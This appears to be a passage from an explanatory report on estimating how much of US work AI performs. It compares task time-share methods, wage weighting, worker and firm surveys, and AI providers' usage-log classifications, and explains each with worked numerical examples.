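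So the gap narrows the answer considerably, but the researchers chose it rather than observing it in the job. Timing tasks directly would narrow the answer with better evidence. In the three-task example, timing only the claims fixes their share at 57% and limits the report's share to between 6% and 43%, and timing one more task fixes the remaining shares.

#### How well the estimates hold up

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues searched for the solutions that differ most from the one they published. On average, the most different solution they found was equivalent to moving about one hour a day from one task to another. In the worst occupation, it was about four hours. An hour is 14% of the 7-hour budget, which is a large error for a single occupation.

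They also asked workers to rank tasks in five occupations: human resources managers, lawyers, secretaries, software developers and customer service representatives. They recruited 86 people and kept the 52 who passed their quality checks, which left 10 or 11 per occupation. To compare rankings they used Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. Between the program's ranking and the workers' combined ranking, τ ranged from 0.50 to 0.66 across the occupations. If there are no ties, a τ of 0.50 means that the two rankings put 75% of pairs of tasks in the same order. Customer service representatives had the lowest τ, which narrowly missed statistical significance.

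These numbers look better given how much the workers disagreed among themselves. An individual worker's ranking matched the combined one at 0.46 to 0.67 on average, so the program did about as well as a typical worker. But all five are office occupations, so we can't tell much from them about how well the method works for nurses or forestry workers. The workers also only ranked the tasks, without timing them, and the three-task example shows how much the shares can vary under a single correct ranking.

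The shares from Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues have a rank correlation of 0.55 with those from Tamkin and McCrory over 16,510 tasks. This is weaker evidence for the shares than it seems. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues chose their 70% cut-off for the model's answers partly because it gave the best match with Tamkin and McCrory's shares. Both sets also come from language models, which may make the same errors about a job.

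O*NET's task frequencies also need scrutiny, because Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues assume they are correct and only spot-check them. The top answer, "hourly or more", counts as 7 times a day however often the task is done. A cashier who takes 150 payments of two minutes each spends 5 hours on them, or 71% of a 7-hour day. If the cashier also has ten other tasks, each done once a day and each longer than taking a payment, the method can assign payments at most 7/17 of the day, or 41%, as long as it correctly ranks them as the shortest task. The method is therefore likely to understate the time spent on short, highly repetitive work.

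Multiplying average frequency by average duration also assumes that the two are unrelated across workers. If faster workers do more instances of a task, the product overstates the total time spent on it.

Even so, this is the best available method for estimating a time share, because only it lets task durations differ while keeping the total within a working day. Running it for 876 occupations cost $250. The ranking study paid workers $1,290, so extending it to all 876 occupations at the same rate would cost about $226,000. That is a small sum for a statistical office, although workers in rare occupations would be hard to find. Asking the same workers how long each task takes would add little to the cost and supply the missing information.

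### How exposure changes when time replaces task counts

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues applied their shares to an updated version of the exposure ratings from Eloundou and co-authors. The changes for some occupations are enormous:

| Occupation | Exposed share of tasks | Exposed share of time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Massage therapists | 44% | 16% |
| Forest and conservation workers | 29% | about 4% |
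| Actuaries | 37% | 89% |

Massage therapists have several exposed tasks, such as keeping treatment records and referring clients elsewhere, but they spend most of the day giving massages. AI could help forestry workers keep tallies of trees, but they spend their time felling trees and driving bulldozers. Many of an actuary's tasks, by contrast, involve other people, such as negotiating terms or testifying before public agencies, but actuaries spend most of their hours calculating premiums and analysing statistics.

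Weighting tasks by time lowers measured exposure for most occupations and raises it for the most exposed. Of the 11 occupations that dropped out of the 25 most exposed, nine were clerical or customer service jobs. Four of the 11 became more exposed but were overtaken by other occupations. Bookkeeping clerks, for example, went from being exposed in 76% of their tasks to 80% of their time, but actuaries, economists and judicial law clerks rose much further.

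The direction of these changes is more trustworthy than their size. Massage therapists clearly spend most of their time giving massages, even without a linear program to estimate the hours, but the 89% for actuaries depends on how many hours the program assigns to a few long tasks, and its objective favours the longest one. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues report that the more even objective makes no substantial difference, but they compare the distribution of exposure across all occupations. An individual occupation's exposure could change a lot without changing that distribution.

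#### Compound tasks

Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga split compound O*NET tasks before rating them. They divide a chiropractor's diagnostic task, for example, into gathering information, examining the patient and making a diagnosis.

Splitting a task creates a new weighting problem, because O*NET's frequency and importance ratings apply to the whole task. If each piece gets the full weight, a task with three pieces counts three times as much as a task with one. Dividing the weight equally avoids this but can still be far off. If a 30-minute appointment has three pieces and one of them, gathering information, takes 4 minutes, an equal split assigns that piece 10 minutes. This overstates the work of an AI system that takes it over by a factor of 2.5. Each piece therefore needs its own duration, which could be roughly estimated by applying the ranking method to pieces instead of whole tasks.

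#### Time shares from before AI

AI changes how long tasks take, so the estimate depends on when the time shares were measured. Suppose an analyst used to spend 4 hours a day drafting and 4 hours with clients. AI now does three-quarters of the drafting, which leaves the analyst 1 hour. AI is doing 3 of the original 8 task-hours, or 38%. A researcher who measures time shares today finds that drafting takes 1 of the analyst's 5 hours, or 20%, multiplies that by three-quarters, and gets 15%. This underestimate gets worse as AI saves more time.

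Estimating the production share therefore requires time shares from before AI, or estimates of how long each task would take without it. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, notes that Tamkin and McCrory weight tasks by their distribution before AI. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest updating their rankings as workers adopt AI tools. That would help someone studying how people spend their days, but estimating the production share requires the old rankings.

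### Choosing the wage

Weighting tasks by pay instead of hours noticeably changes national totals. Bouquet and Sheffi divided the work of about 84 million full-time-equivalent US workers among tasks. The tasks that language models could speed up when built into other software made up 42% of labour input but 51% of pay. Tasks with no exposure made up 43% of labour input but 34% of pay, because much of that work is manual and poorly paid.

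Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga weight tasks by employment and time, so the 40.2% they found to be within AI's reach is a share of hours. A share of pay would probably be higher, since their criteria also favour office work over manual work.

**Mean or median.** The mean wage is the right choice for a share of the wage bill, because workers times hours times the mean wage equals total pay. The median describes a typical worker and is usually lower, because a few high earners pull the mean up. *Joules-to-GDP* values the output of its leading model at $85.57 per task with mean wages, 15% more than the $74.19 it gets with medians. In a share, this difference partly cancels because the same wages appear in the numerator and the denominator, but it cancels fully only if the ratio of mean to median pay is the same in every occupation. Suppose 100 clerks have a mean wage of $25 and a median of $24,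 and 100 managers have a mean of $80 and a median of $60, all working the same hours. If AI does half of the clerks' work, its share is 11.9% with means and 14.3% with medians.

**Pay or full compensation.** Besides wages, employers pay for pensions and health insurance and owe payroll taxes. Adding these costs raises the dollar value of AI's work but may barely change its share of the total. In the insurance office described earlier, AI completed $3,900 of the $22,000 of work, or 17.7%. If these costs add $10 an hour for clerks and $15 for analysts, the figures become $5,100 out of $29,000, or 17.6%. Full compensation is still the better basis for converting the result into value added, because the national accounts record compensation rather than wages.

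Self-employed people's hours count at the going rate for their occupation, because their own income would overstate the value of those hours. A plumber who owns a business, for example, earns both pay for work and a return on the van and tools. Bouquet and Sheffi include only people who report a non-zero annual wage, which would exclude anyone who lives entirely on business income. If the people left out mostly do physical work, omitting them makes AI's share of the economy look too high.

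**Different tasks in one job.** Wage data give one figure for the whole job, so Bouquet and Sheffi divide an occupation's pay among its tasks in proportion to their shares. They describe this as an imputation and don't claim that each task commands that wage. Suppose a lawyer earns $100 an hour and spends half the week in court and half on filing. A separately hired clerk might do the filing for $25 an hour, and an advocate might do the court work for $175. If AI takes over the filing, it accounts for 50% of the value of the lawyer's work at the lawyer's wage, but 12.5% at the separate wages.

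Both answers are defensible. The lawyer's wage suits a measure of labour saved, because each hour of filing that AI does frees an hour that costs the firm $100, though that hour is worth $100 only if the lawyer has more court work to do. The clerk's wage is a better guide to what the filing is worth. If AI mostly takes over the simple parts of well-paid jobs, a study that uses the lawyer's wage will credit AI with a lot of expensive work.

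**Pay that differs from contribution.** Bouquet and Sheffi point out that wages reflect institutions and rents (pay above what it would take to keep someone in the job) as well as productivity. For example, a licensing rule that keeps competitors out can raise an occupation's pay. No dataset gives the correct wage for each occupation, but the effect of an error is easy to test. If the insurance clerks contributed $30 an hour instead of $25, AI's completed work would be 17.5% of the total instead of 17.7%.

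*Joules-to-GDP* values each task at hours times wage, then averages across occupations with weights built from each sector's GDP and employment. It keeps wages out of the weights to avoid counting them twice. Suppose two occupations have equal employment and hours, one pays $20 an hour and the other $60, and AI completes a two-hour task in each. The tasks are worth $40 and $120, an average of $80. Weighting by wage bill would give the second occupation three times the weight of the first and raise the average to $100, because the wage would enter both the value and the weight. The same mistake is easy to make with published figures, for example by weighting a benchmark result in dollars by occupational pay.

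### Which choices move the total most

Changes in pay hardly affected the insurance office because AI completed a similar fraction of the work in both occupations: 15% of the clerks' hours and 20% of the analysts'. If *v* is a task's share of the wage bill and *a* is AI's part in it, the production share is Σ *v* × *a*. Switching to new weights *v*′ changes the total by

Σ (*v*′ − *v*) × *a*

Both sets of weights add up to 1, so if *a* is the same for every task, the change is zero. The choice of weights matters only to the extent that it shifts weight between tasks where AI does a lot and tasks where it does little.

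Time shares therefore tend to matter most within an occupation, where AI may do all of one task and none of the next. They changed the figure for actuaries by 50 percentage points. Many of these errors offset one another in a national total, but a consistent bias remains. If people use AI mainly for long tasks such as analysis and drafting, frequency weights will understate its share everywhere. The choice between weighting by hours and by pay matters next most, changing the share by about nine points in Bouquet and Sheffi's estimates. The choice of mean or median wages and the treatment of benefits usually affect the share less, though they can change the dollar value considerably.

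The best way to improve the national total is to measure how long more tasks take. Bouquet and Sheffi find that the largest 1% of their tasks, 85 in all, account for 22.6% of the wage bill, and the largest 10% account for 66.3%. A study that timed about 850 tasks could therefore replace most of the guesswork in the total, though the list of tasks to time would change as results came in, because these shares depend on frequency weights.

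## Estimating AI's part from surveys of workers and firms

The formula for the production share also requires an estimate of AI's part in each task. The most direct way to get one is to ask the people who do the work. The most detailed US data come from the Real-Time Population Survey (RPS), an online survey of adults aged 18 to 64, which has included questions about generative AI (systems such as ChatGPT that produce text, images, audio or video) since August 2024.

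### The Real-Time Population Survey

Each quarterly wave of the RPS has about 5,000 respondents. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) explain in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* that the survey copies much of its wording from the Current Population Survey, the government's household survey of employment. They weight the answers so that the mix of ages, incomes, occupations and other characteristics matches the official data. The results also come close to those of government surveys on hours worked and job tenure, which the weights don't target.

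O*NET lists 2,040 "detailed work activities", too many to ask each worker about, so since August 2025 the researchers have shown each worker only ten. The worker types in a job title, software matches it to an occupation, and the survey lists the ten activities that matter most in that occupation. Workers tick the ones they do, 4.7 on average, and then the ones for which they regularly use generative AI. If 200 respondents prepare research reports and 120 of them regularly use generative AI to do so, the adoption rate for that task is 60%.

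The ten most important tasks may not be the ones that take the most time. Bick and colleagues accept that the list omits a meaningful share of work, but they find that the relative frequencies of the listed tasks roughly match those implied by O*NET and official employment figures.

### From days and hours to a share of working time

The RPS also has two questions about time for people who used generative AI for their job last week. The first is whether they used it on one workday, more than one or every workday. The second is how long they actively used it on those days: under 15 minutes, 15 minutes to an hour, one to four hours, or more than four. According to the notes to Bick, Blandin and Deming's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Work Hours Assisted*, each pair of answers gives a lower and an upper bound on the hours, and the published series uses the midpoint.

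Suppose an analyst who worked five eight-hour days reports using AI on "more than one workday" and for "one to four hours" a day. Her total could be as low as 2 hours (two days of one hour) or as high as 16 (four days of four hours). The midpoint is 9 hours, or 22.5% of the week, but the true share could be anywhere from 5% to 40%. Averaging over thousands of people doesn't remove this uncertainty, because most of them could be near the bottom of their brackets. Bick, Blandin and Deming estimated that generative AI assisted between 1% and 5% of all US work hours in late 2024.

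The midpoint for the second quarter of 2026 is 6.3%, according to The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, which presents the series from the St. Louis Fed's public database. That quarter, 39.2% of employed adults had used generative AI for work in the previous week.

The share of hours varies a lot by occupation. It was 15.1% in computer and mathematical jobs in that quarter, and Bick and colleagues give 4.6% for production jobs such as assembly and machine operation. But single quarters are noisy. Over the latest four, the figure for production jobs went from 5.7% to 3.7%, back to 5.7% and then to 4.6%. The averages for those four quarters are 11.8% for computer and mathematical jobs and 4.9% for production jobs.

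The 6.3% figure counts use without weighting it by wages. If the computer workers earned $50 an hour, the production workers earned $20, and both groups worked the same number of hours, AI would assist 9.9% of their combined hours in the latest quarter, but those hours would account for 12.1% of their combined pay. Wage weighting would probably raise the national figure too, since the heaviest users tend to be in well-paid jobs.

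### Which tasks people use AI for

Bick and colleagues pooled four survey waves, from August 2025 to May 2026, and describe adoption as widespread but shallow. The share of workers using generative AI exceeds 20% in four out of five occupations and for two out of five tasks. It exceeds 70% in about one in six occupations, including computer and information research scientists (87%), but the highest share for any task is 61%, for reading documents to gather technical information.

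Rates of AI use are higher for occupations than for tasks because a worker who uses AI for any part of the job counts as a user. If 30% of an office's staff use AI only for drafting and a different 30% use it only for data analysis, 60% of the staff use AI, but the rate for each task is only 30%. Using occupation rates in the formula therefore overstates AI's part.

Task rates are a better starting point, but they need a measure of how much AI contributes when someone uses it. Bick and colleagues write the effect on productivity as

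gain = Σ *ω* × *a* × *g*

where *ω* is a task's share of all work, *a* is its adoption rate and *g* is the gain in productivity among adopters. A task that makes up 2% of all work, with an adoption rate of 50% and a gain of 30%, adds 0.3% to output. The RPS supplies *a* directly. Its version of *ω* records how many people do a task rather than for how long, so time shares and wages are better weights for the production share.

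People who do the same task differ widely in whether they use AI for it. The task explains only 11% of the variation in AI use, and adding who the worker is raises this to 44%. Bick and colleagues suspect that people learn to use AI on one task and then apply it to others. Users with at least six months' experience do use AI for 0.4 more tasks than newer users, but this may be because they are keener on technology.

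To address that objection, Bick and colleagues look at workers whose other tasks are commonly done with AI. They estimate that using AI for an extra 10% of one's other tasks raises the chance of using it for the remaining task by 5 to 7 percentage points. The estimate assumes that, within an occupation, keen AI users don't end up with the tasks suited to AI, which is doubtful because people often choose some of their own work. If the learning explanation is right, adoption would keep rising even if the models stopped improving.

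### How well exposure predicts adoption

Bick and colleagues also tested whether exposure scores predict who uses AI. Across occupations, the scores explain between 5% and 53% of the variation in adoption, except for a 2018 score for machine learning, which explains under 1%. The ratings by Eloundou and co-authors explain 5% in the version that assumes the least capable AI and 50% in the most generous version. Across tasks, the three versions of these ratings explain from 7% to 44%. According to Bick and colleagues, a 2024 survey of German workers also found that exposure predicts adoption only moderately well.

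Exposure measures overpredict the use of generative AI in some clerical jobs. Based on exposure, 54% of receptionists would be expected to use it, but 8% do. For customer service representatives, the figures are 61% and 30%. Confidentiality rules, fixed procedures and weak incentives to experiment could all explain the gap. Clerical jobs like these are prominent in lists of exposed occupations, so multiplying exposure by a single national adoption rate would greatly overestimate how much of their work involves AI.

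Some of the adoption rates that exceed predictions look suspicious. The rate for construction equipment operators is 61%, against a predicted 20%. Bick and colleagues suggest that such workers have more autonomy, but they include any occupation with at least 20 respondents, and with only 20, a rate of 60% has a standard error of about 11 points. In a long list of occupations, those with the largest gaps also tend to have the largest errors.

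### What firms report

The Census Bureau asks businesses about AI every two weeks in its Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which has a sample of about 1.2 million firms. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analyses a supplement to the survey that drew about 117,000 responses between November 2025 and February 2026. According to its abstract, 18% of firms use AI in a business function, or 32% when firms are weighted by employment.

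The percentage of firms that use AI and the percentage of workers employed at those firms come from the same survey answers. An economy might have 90 small firms with 10 employees each and 10 large ones with 210 each. If 9 of the small firms and 5 of the large ones use AI, that is 14% of firms, but they employ 1,140 of the 3,000 workers, or 38%. US employment is even more concentrated in large firms. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95% of all firms and employ 27% of workers, while firms with 250 or more make up 0.9% and employ 56%. The largest firms are also the most likely to use AI.

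The 32% is therefore the share of workers whose employer uses AI somewhere. Surveys from around the same time give very different figures for what sounds like the same thing:

| Survey | What the percentage counts | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Census firm survey | Firms that use AI in any function | 18% |
| Census firm survey, weighted | Workers whose employer does so | 32% |
| RPS | Workers who use generative AI for their job | 41% |
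| Survey of Business Uncertainty | Workers whose employer uses language models | 54% |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty | Workers whose employer uses any AI | 78% |

The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta's Survey of Business Uncertainty, which goes to senior executives, gives a figure of 78% for AI use, compared with the Census Bureau's 18%. Allen thinks the mix of firm sizes explains a considerable part of this gap. But the Census Bureau's own weighted figure is only 14 points higher, so most of the 60-point gap must come from the questions and from who answers them. Allen suggests that firms may take the Census question to mean substantial use, and that executives may feel pressure to report AI use as a sign of efficiency.

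Reported AI use depends heavily on how the survey question is worded. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked about AI "in producing goods or services", and it now asks about AI in any business function. Allen finds that the change alone came with a jump of 7.5 percentage points in manufacturing, which more than doubled the reported rate. A chart that joins the two series will make the change in wording look like a boom in AI use. On the new wording, just over 21% of firms used AI in the second quarter of 2026, according to TechInformed's report on a BEA working paper.

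Most firms that use AI use it narrowly. *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (Grundy and Breaux, 2026) lists finance, human resources and customer service among the 15 business functions the supplement covers. Bonney and colleagues find that 57% of firms using AI have it in three functions or fewer. Two-thirds use it only to help people with tasks, and of the firms that have replaced tasks with AI, 71% have replaced only a small number. These answers help rule out extreme claims about AI's share of work, but they don't include hours, so they can't be used to calculate that share.

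### How much of a task people hand over

Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos asked 1,106 employed Americans in July 2026 about ten common tasks, including how much of each task AI performs. Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) reports that AI does all or nearly all of the task for 10% of the workers who design computer systems or software. The share is below 7% for each of the other nine tasks. Far more workers make some use of AI, from 25% of those who maintain records to 57% of those who design software.

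These figures give a rough ceiling for the completion count. If people who hand over software design do about as much of it as everyone else, AI completes at most around 10% of that work, and probably less, because "nearly all" leaves some of the work to the person. People also used only 6% of AI outputs unchanged, and 66% with minor edits or none.

Epoch AI found that workers saved time on 37% of the tasks where AI did part of the work and on 53% of those where it did most or all. About one task in six took longer than before. Twenty percent of respondents now give AI at least one task that they or their team used to pass to a coworker or contractor. A survey about time can miss those savings. For example, an editor who now gives AI the translations she used to send to a freelancer may save none of her own time, even though the freelancer loses ten hours of work.

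The government now also asks households about time savings. In the U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026), 55% of workers surveyed in March 2026 said they had used AI on the job for at least one of 11 tasks, and 70% of those had used it in the past week. That works out to 38.5% of all workers, close to the 39.2% in the RPS. But the Census Bureau's definition of AI is broader and includes voice recognition, so some of the agreement may be luck.

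People who had used AI in the past week then estimated how many more hours they would have needed to finish their work without it:

| Additional hours needed without AI | Share of the past week's users |
| --- | --- |
| Less than 1 | 25% |
| 1 to 2 | 31% |
| 3 to 4 | 15% |
| More than 4 | 15% |
| None | 10% |
| AI made the work take longer | 3% |

These answers can be converted into a share of working hours by using the midpoint of each closed bracket, counting "more than 4" as 6 hours, and subtracting one hour for each person whom AI slowed down. The average user then saves about 2 hours. Averaged over all workers, that is 2.0% of a 38-hour week. The estimate depends heavily on the value chosen for the open top bracket, since counting it as 5 hours gives 1.9% and counting it as 10 gives 2.6%.

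The RPS figure is similar. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, Bick, Blandin and Deming estimate that the hours saved equaled 2.17% of all work hours in the second quarter of 2026.

### From assisted hours to human-equivalent hours

A survey has to ask extra questions to get from the hours a person spent using AI to the hours of human work that the AI did. Suppose an analyst gives these answers about last week:

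| Question | Answer |
| --- | --- |
| How many hours did you work? | 40 |
| During how many of those hours did you use AI? | 10 |
| How many more hours would the same work have taken without AI? | 4 |
| How many of the 10 hours went on instructing, checking and correcting the AI? | 3 |

The first two answers give a use count of 10 hours out of 40, or 25%, which doesn't measure how much AI contributed. Measuring that requires the third question. Without AI, the week's work would have taken 44 hours, so AI saved 4 of 44 task-hours, and the net count is 9%.

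The fourth answer gives the human-equivalent hours. Of the 10 assisted hours, the analyst spent 7 on her own part of the work. Without AI, the same work would have taken 14 hours, so the AI did the other 7. In general,

human-equivalent hours = hours saved + hours spent instructing, checking and correcting the AI

If the analyst had spent 6 hours on the AI instead of 3 and still saved 4, the AI would have done 10 hours of work. The net count would be the same, but human supervision would take twice as long. The total hours of AI work is a broader measure than the completion count because it includes passages the AI wrote in tasks it shared with the analyst.

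The Census household survey and the RPS both include the third question, so they can supply a net count. The RPS count is 2.17 ÷ 102.17, or 2.1% of task-hours. Arnon's 40% estimate of exposed labour income is about nineteen times as large. The net count depends only on total hours and hours saved, so the wide brackets for assisted hours don't affect it. They do affect the ratio of hours saved to hours assisted. That ratio is about 34% in the latest quarter, nearly the same as the 33% productivity gain per hour of use in Bloomberg Law's *US Workers See AI-Induced Productivity Growth, Fed Survey Shows* (2025).

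Workers asked about "the same work" may also overstate the hours AI saved them. If the analyst used AI to run an extra comparison that she would otherwise have skipped, she may count the hours it would have taken her without AI as hours saved. Epoch AI's *AI is a common workplace tool* (2026) found that 21% of people who use AI at least as much for work as for personal tasks had started doing new tasks because of it. A survey should therefore ask whether the person would have done the work, or paid someone to do it, without AI. If not, the hours belong on the separate line for work that nobody would have bought.

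### Where the answers go wrong

**Recall.** Few people can remember whether they used a chatbot for 50 or 70 minutes on a given day, but the difference changes which RPS bracket they fall into. Narrower brackets and daily diaries would help. A cheaper remedy is to log the computer use of a few hundred volunteers, compare the logs with their survey answers, and use the differences to correct everyone else's answers. Time saved is harder to estimate because people have to imagine a week without AI, and their guesses may differ from measured times. Asking about one task they finished yesterday would at least give them something specific to imagine.

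**Embedded AI.** The RPS gives ChatGPT, Gemini and Midjourney as examples of generative AI. A lawyer whose word processor finishes her sentences may not think of that as using AI, so Bick and colleagues treat their adoption rates as a lower bound. Survey designers can instead ask about features, with questions such as "Did your email program draft a reply that you sent?" For software that works in the background, the IT department is a better source than the user.

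The share of workers who use AI can't exceed the share whose employer has at least one worker who uses it. In the RPS, 41% of workers used generative AI for their job in November 2025. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* finds that workers use AI in 23% of firms, and that those firms account for 41% of employment. Both figures could be right only if nearly everybody at those firms used AI. The populations differ somewhat, since the Census survey leaves out farms and people who work alone, but it seems likely that the firms' respondents don't know about a lot of the use, or that the RPS overstates it.

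Allen doubts that hidden use still explains much, because executives now report such high rates of AI use. This argument is fair for the executives' survey but weaker for the Census survey, in which about a tenth of respondents said they did not know whether their firm used AI. The best test would be to survey managers and staff at the same firms and promise the staff anonymity.

**Online panels.** RPS respondents come from a commercial panel whose members sign up online and are paid to complete surveys. Weighting can correct for age and income, but people who answer web surveys for money may also be more comfortable with AI than others of the same age and income. In the Federal Reserve's October 2025 household survey, one in four workers used generative AI on the job (The Washington Times, 2026). Ipsos' *American workers assess AI impact* (2026) found that three in ten workers use AI at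 least weekly.

If the true weekly figure were 30% instead of 39.2%, and users spent as much time on AI as in the RPS, the share of assisted hours would be 4.8% instead of 6.3%. However, Bick and colleagues report that ChatGPT use in the RPS closely matches a survey that recruited people by random address, and the RPS is also consistent with the Census household survey. Recruiting by random address, as Ipsos does for Epoch AI's polls, removes the bias that comes from people volunteering for a panel. Adding a few questions on AI to the Current Population Survey would be better still because its sample is much larger.

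The RPS counts only the time people spend actively using AI, so it misses the time AI agents (systems that carry out a job on their own over many steps) spend working unattended. Suppose an engineer takes ten minutes to give an agent work that would have taken her 30 hours, and then goes home. The survey records under 15 minutes of assisted time. Its question about time saved captures more of the work, but the top bracket is "more than 4 hours", so if researchers count that as 5 hours, they miss 25 of the 30. This error will grow as people hand over longer jobs. The survey would fix it by letting people write in the number of hours saved, or by asking them to list the jobs they handed over and estimate how long each would have taken a person.

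Surveys of workers cannot cover AI agents that no individual worker is responsible for, such as a company system that sorts insurance claims overnight. To include this work, firms would have to estimate how many staff hours last week's automated work would have required, leaving out any agents their employees had already reported. Usage records capture this work without relying on anyone's memory, but they divide work into tasks very differently from surveys.

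## Estimating AI's part from records of AI use

AI companies log what people ask their systems to do. The logs cover far more uses than a survey could ask about, but they contain only text, so researchers have to infer tasks and hours from it. *Google's AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0* (Iscenko, Strand and colleagues, 2026) analyses 14.7 million interactions with Google's Gemini models from 6 to 19 April 2026. Roughly equal numbers come from the Gemini app, the AI Mode of Google Search, and the Gemini API, which other software uses to send requests to the models. The researchers reweight the interactions to match actual traffic.

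### From a conversation to a task

Suppose an analyst at an insurance office pastes in 40 water-damage claims and asks Gemini to summarise them for a meeting. Google's software would process the conversation in six steps:

1. Filters remove contact details, financial records, health information and other identifying details, and random codes replace the user identifiers.
2. A Gemini model decides whether the conversation is part of someone's job. Job hunting and studying don't count as work.
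3. The model writes one or two sentences about the professional task and lists the specialised knowledge and tools involved. The software then discards the conversation itself.
4. Clustering software converts each summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and groups similar summaries. It deletes any cluster with fewer than 10 users.
5. A model assigns the whole cluster to a broad group of occupations, then to one occupation in that group, then to one of that occupation's O*NET tasks. The software shuffles the options each time, because the order of a list affects which option a language model picks.
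6. A model labels what the people in the cluster wanted from AI: to do the task from end to end, to produce a draft or part of it, to review their work, to discuss ideas, or to supply information.

To test the classifier, Iscenko and colleagues had Gemini write roughly 18,800 artificial conversations, each based on a known task or household activity. Some had typos, missing context or messy attachments.

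| What the classifier had to identify | Number of options | Correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Work or private use | 2 | 93.7% |
| Major occupational group | 23 | 71.6% |
| Occupation | 1,016 | 42.5% |
| O*NET task | 18,797 | 22.6% |

Three in-house raters also checked 120 clusters of real work conversations and judged 85.8% of the task labels reasonable, meaning that any mismatch was too small to distort the economic interpretation. The gap between 22.6% and 85.8% is partly due to overlap between O*NET tasks, since a rater may accept a label they wouldn't have chosen. But the raters saw only the summaries, so they could not tell when one misdescribed the underlying conversations.

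Even with the 93.7% figure, the classifier could overstate the share of work use, because most use of the app and AI Mode is private. Suppose it mislabels 6.3% of work conversations and the same share of private ones. If 88 of 1,000 conversations were for work, it would label 82 of those as work, along with 58 of the 912 private ones. The researchers would then report a work share of 14%, which is Google's published figure, when the true share was about 9%. About two in five "work" conversations would be private. The two error rates probably differ in practice, and anyone who knew both could correct the estimate.

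### What the providers found

Iscenko and colleagues report that AI use spans occupations that make up 88% of US employment. An occupation counts if the sample contains at least 50 Gemini users worldwide doing its work, so the figure could be this high even if people used AI very little in each occupation.

They also find that in the median occupation with any use, people use AI for 21% of the tasks. A task counts if at least 25 people worldwide used Gemini for it, and the median leaves out the 29% of occupations with no such task. An occupation with a million members and ten tasks would score 20% if 25 members used Gemini for one task and another 25 used it for a second, even if no other member ever used AI. A larger sample would push more tasks over the threshold and raise the score without any change in how people work. The 21% therefore measures how many kinds of work AI has reached,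 so it can't serve as AI's part in the formula.

The intent labels are more useful for estimating the production share. Non-routine cognitive tasks, such as analysis and design, account for 65% of work interactions. People try to automate the task from end to end in less than 10% of these, compared with more than a quarter of interactions involving routine cognitive tasks. If the shares were exactly 10% and 25%, and nobody delegated any other kind of task, people would be delegating the whole task in about 12% of work interactions.

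This estimate may be too low, because the model gives each cluster one label, and a cluster contains 27 interactions on average. If people ask for a finished report in 8 of those interactions and a draft in the other 19, all 27 may count as drafting. Iscenko and colleagues acknowledge that a cluster can contain several intents and call the classification preliminary.

Anthropic's figures for Claude are much higher. Its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, divides conversations into "augmentation", where the person and the AI collaborate, and "automation", where the person delegates. Iscenko and colleagues cite 52% augmentation and 45% automation from an earlier edition. The next edition used a sample of one million conversations from Claude.ai and Anthropic's API, according to The Decoder. PPC Land reports that augmentation on Claude.ai reached 53% in February 2026.

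The different definitions alone could produce a large gap in measured delegation between Claude and Gemini users, though Claude users may also delegate more. Google has a separate category for drafts that need substantial editing, while Anthropic has to put the same requests under one of its two headings. Automation also fell sharply in Anthropic's API data between the two editions, which PPC Land attributes to a change in how workflows were classified.

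In the newest edition (June 2026), Anthropic (2026) replaced its one-week samples with continuous sampling and added Cowork and Claude Code, two products in which Claude can do longer jobs. The median chat or Cowork conversation that produces a blog post or article has 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produces one has a single human prompt. Records of chat alone will therefore understate delegation as people move to these other products.

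OpenAI and Microsoft have published similar studies of ChatGPT and Copilot, but they count use differently. As Bick and colleagues explain, OpenAI's study (by Chatterji and co-authors) treats each user message as one chat and classifies it using the ten previous messages as context. A blog post that takes 13 messages would count 13 times in that study and once in Anthropic's. Microsoft's study, by Tomlinson and co-authors, counts whole conversations and can divide one conversation among several activities. It also scores the user's goal separately from what the AI does. If someone asks how to fix a printer, the goal is a repair, but the AI only gives instructions. This distinction helps in estimating the production share because it avoids counting a repair the person did by hand as the AI's work.

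### Estimating hours from transcripts

Counts of conversations don't measure how much work each one replaced. Tamkin and McCrory used a language model to estimate, from real Claude transcripts, how long each task would have taken the user without AI. They then matched the transcripts and estimates to O*NET tasks. If the model's estimate for the insurance analyst's summary of claims is three hours, then the task's estimated human-equivalent hours are three.

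According to Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, Tamkin and McCrory checked these estimates against human judgements for some of the tasks. But human judgements are also guesses, and two sets of guesses can agree on which tasks take longest while both get the total wrong. If a model doubled every true duration, it would rank the tasks perfectly, but its total would be twice the true total. Timing people as they do a sample of the same tasks without AI would be a stronger test.

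The transcript also leaves out everything that happens outside the chat. Suppose the analyst spends 10 minutes with Gemini, then 50 minutes comparing the summary with the claims and rewriting two paragraphs. She has saved two hours, but a researcher who subtracts only the time in the chat will put the saving at 2 hours and 50 minutes. If she instead decides the summary is useless and writes her own, she has lost an hour, but the transcript is the same.

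Transcripts can also mix the person's work with the AI's. If the analyst pastes in a draft that took her two hours and asks for a shorter version, the AI only does the shortening. A model that estimates the time needed to produce the finished document will also count her two hours as the AI's work.

Tamkin and McCrory used their time estimates to project the productivity gain for the whole economy. Bick and colleagues point out that this projection assumes everyone adopts AI for the tasks it suits. It therefore estimates AI's potential effect, even though its inputs come from actual use.

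#### Hours that agents run

Counting the hours that AI agents run is no substitute for estimating how much of the work they do. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026 interactive agents at the company worked 6 hours for every hour worked by employees. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports from the same study that agents spend around 80% of their session time waiting for human input. If the 6 hours include waiting at that rate, only 1.2 of them are active. An active hour could also produce what a person does in ten minutes or in a week.

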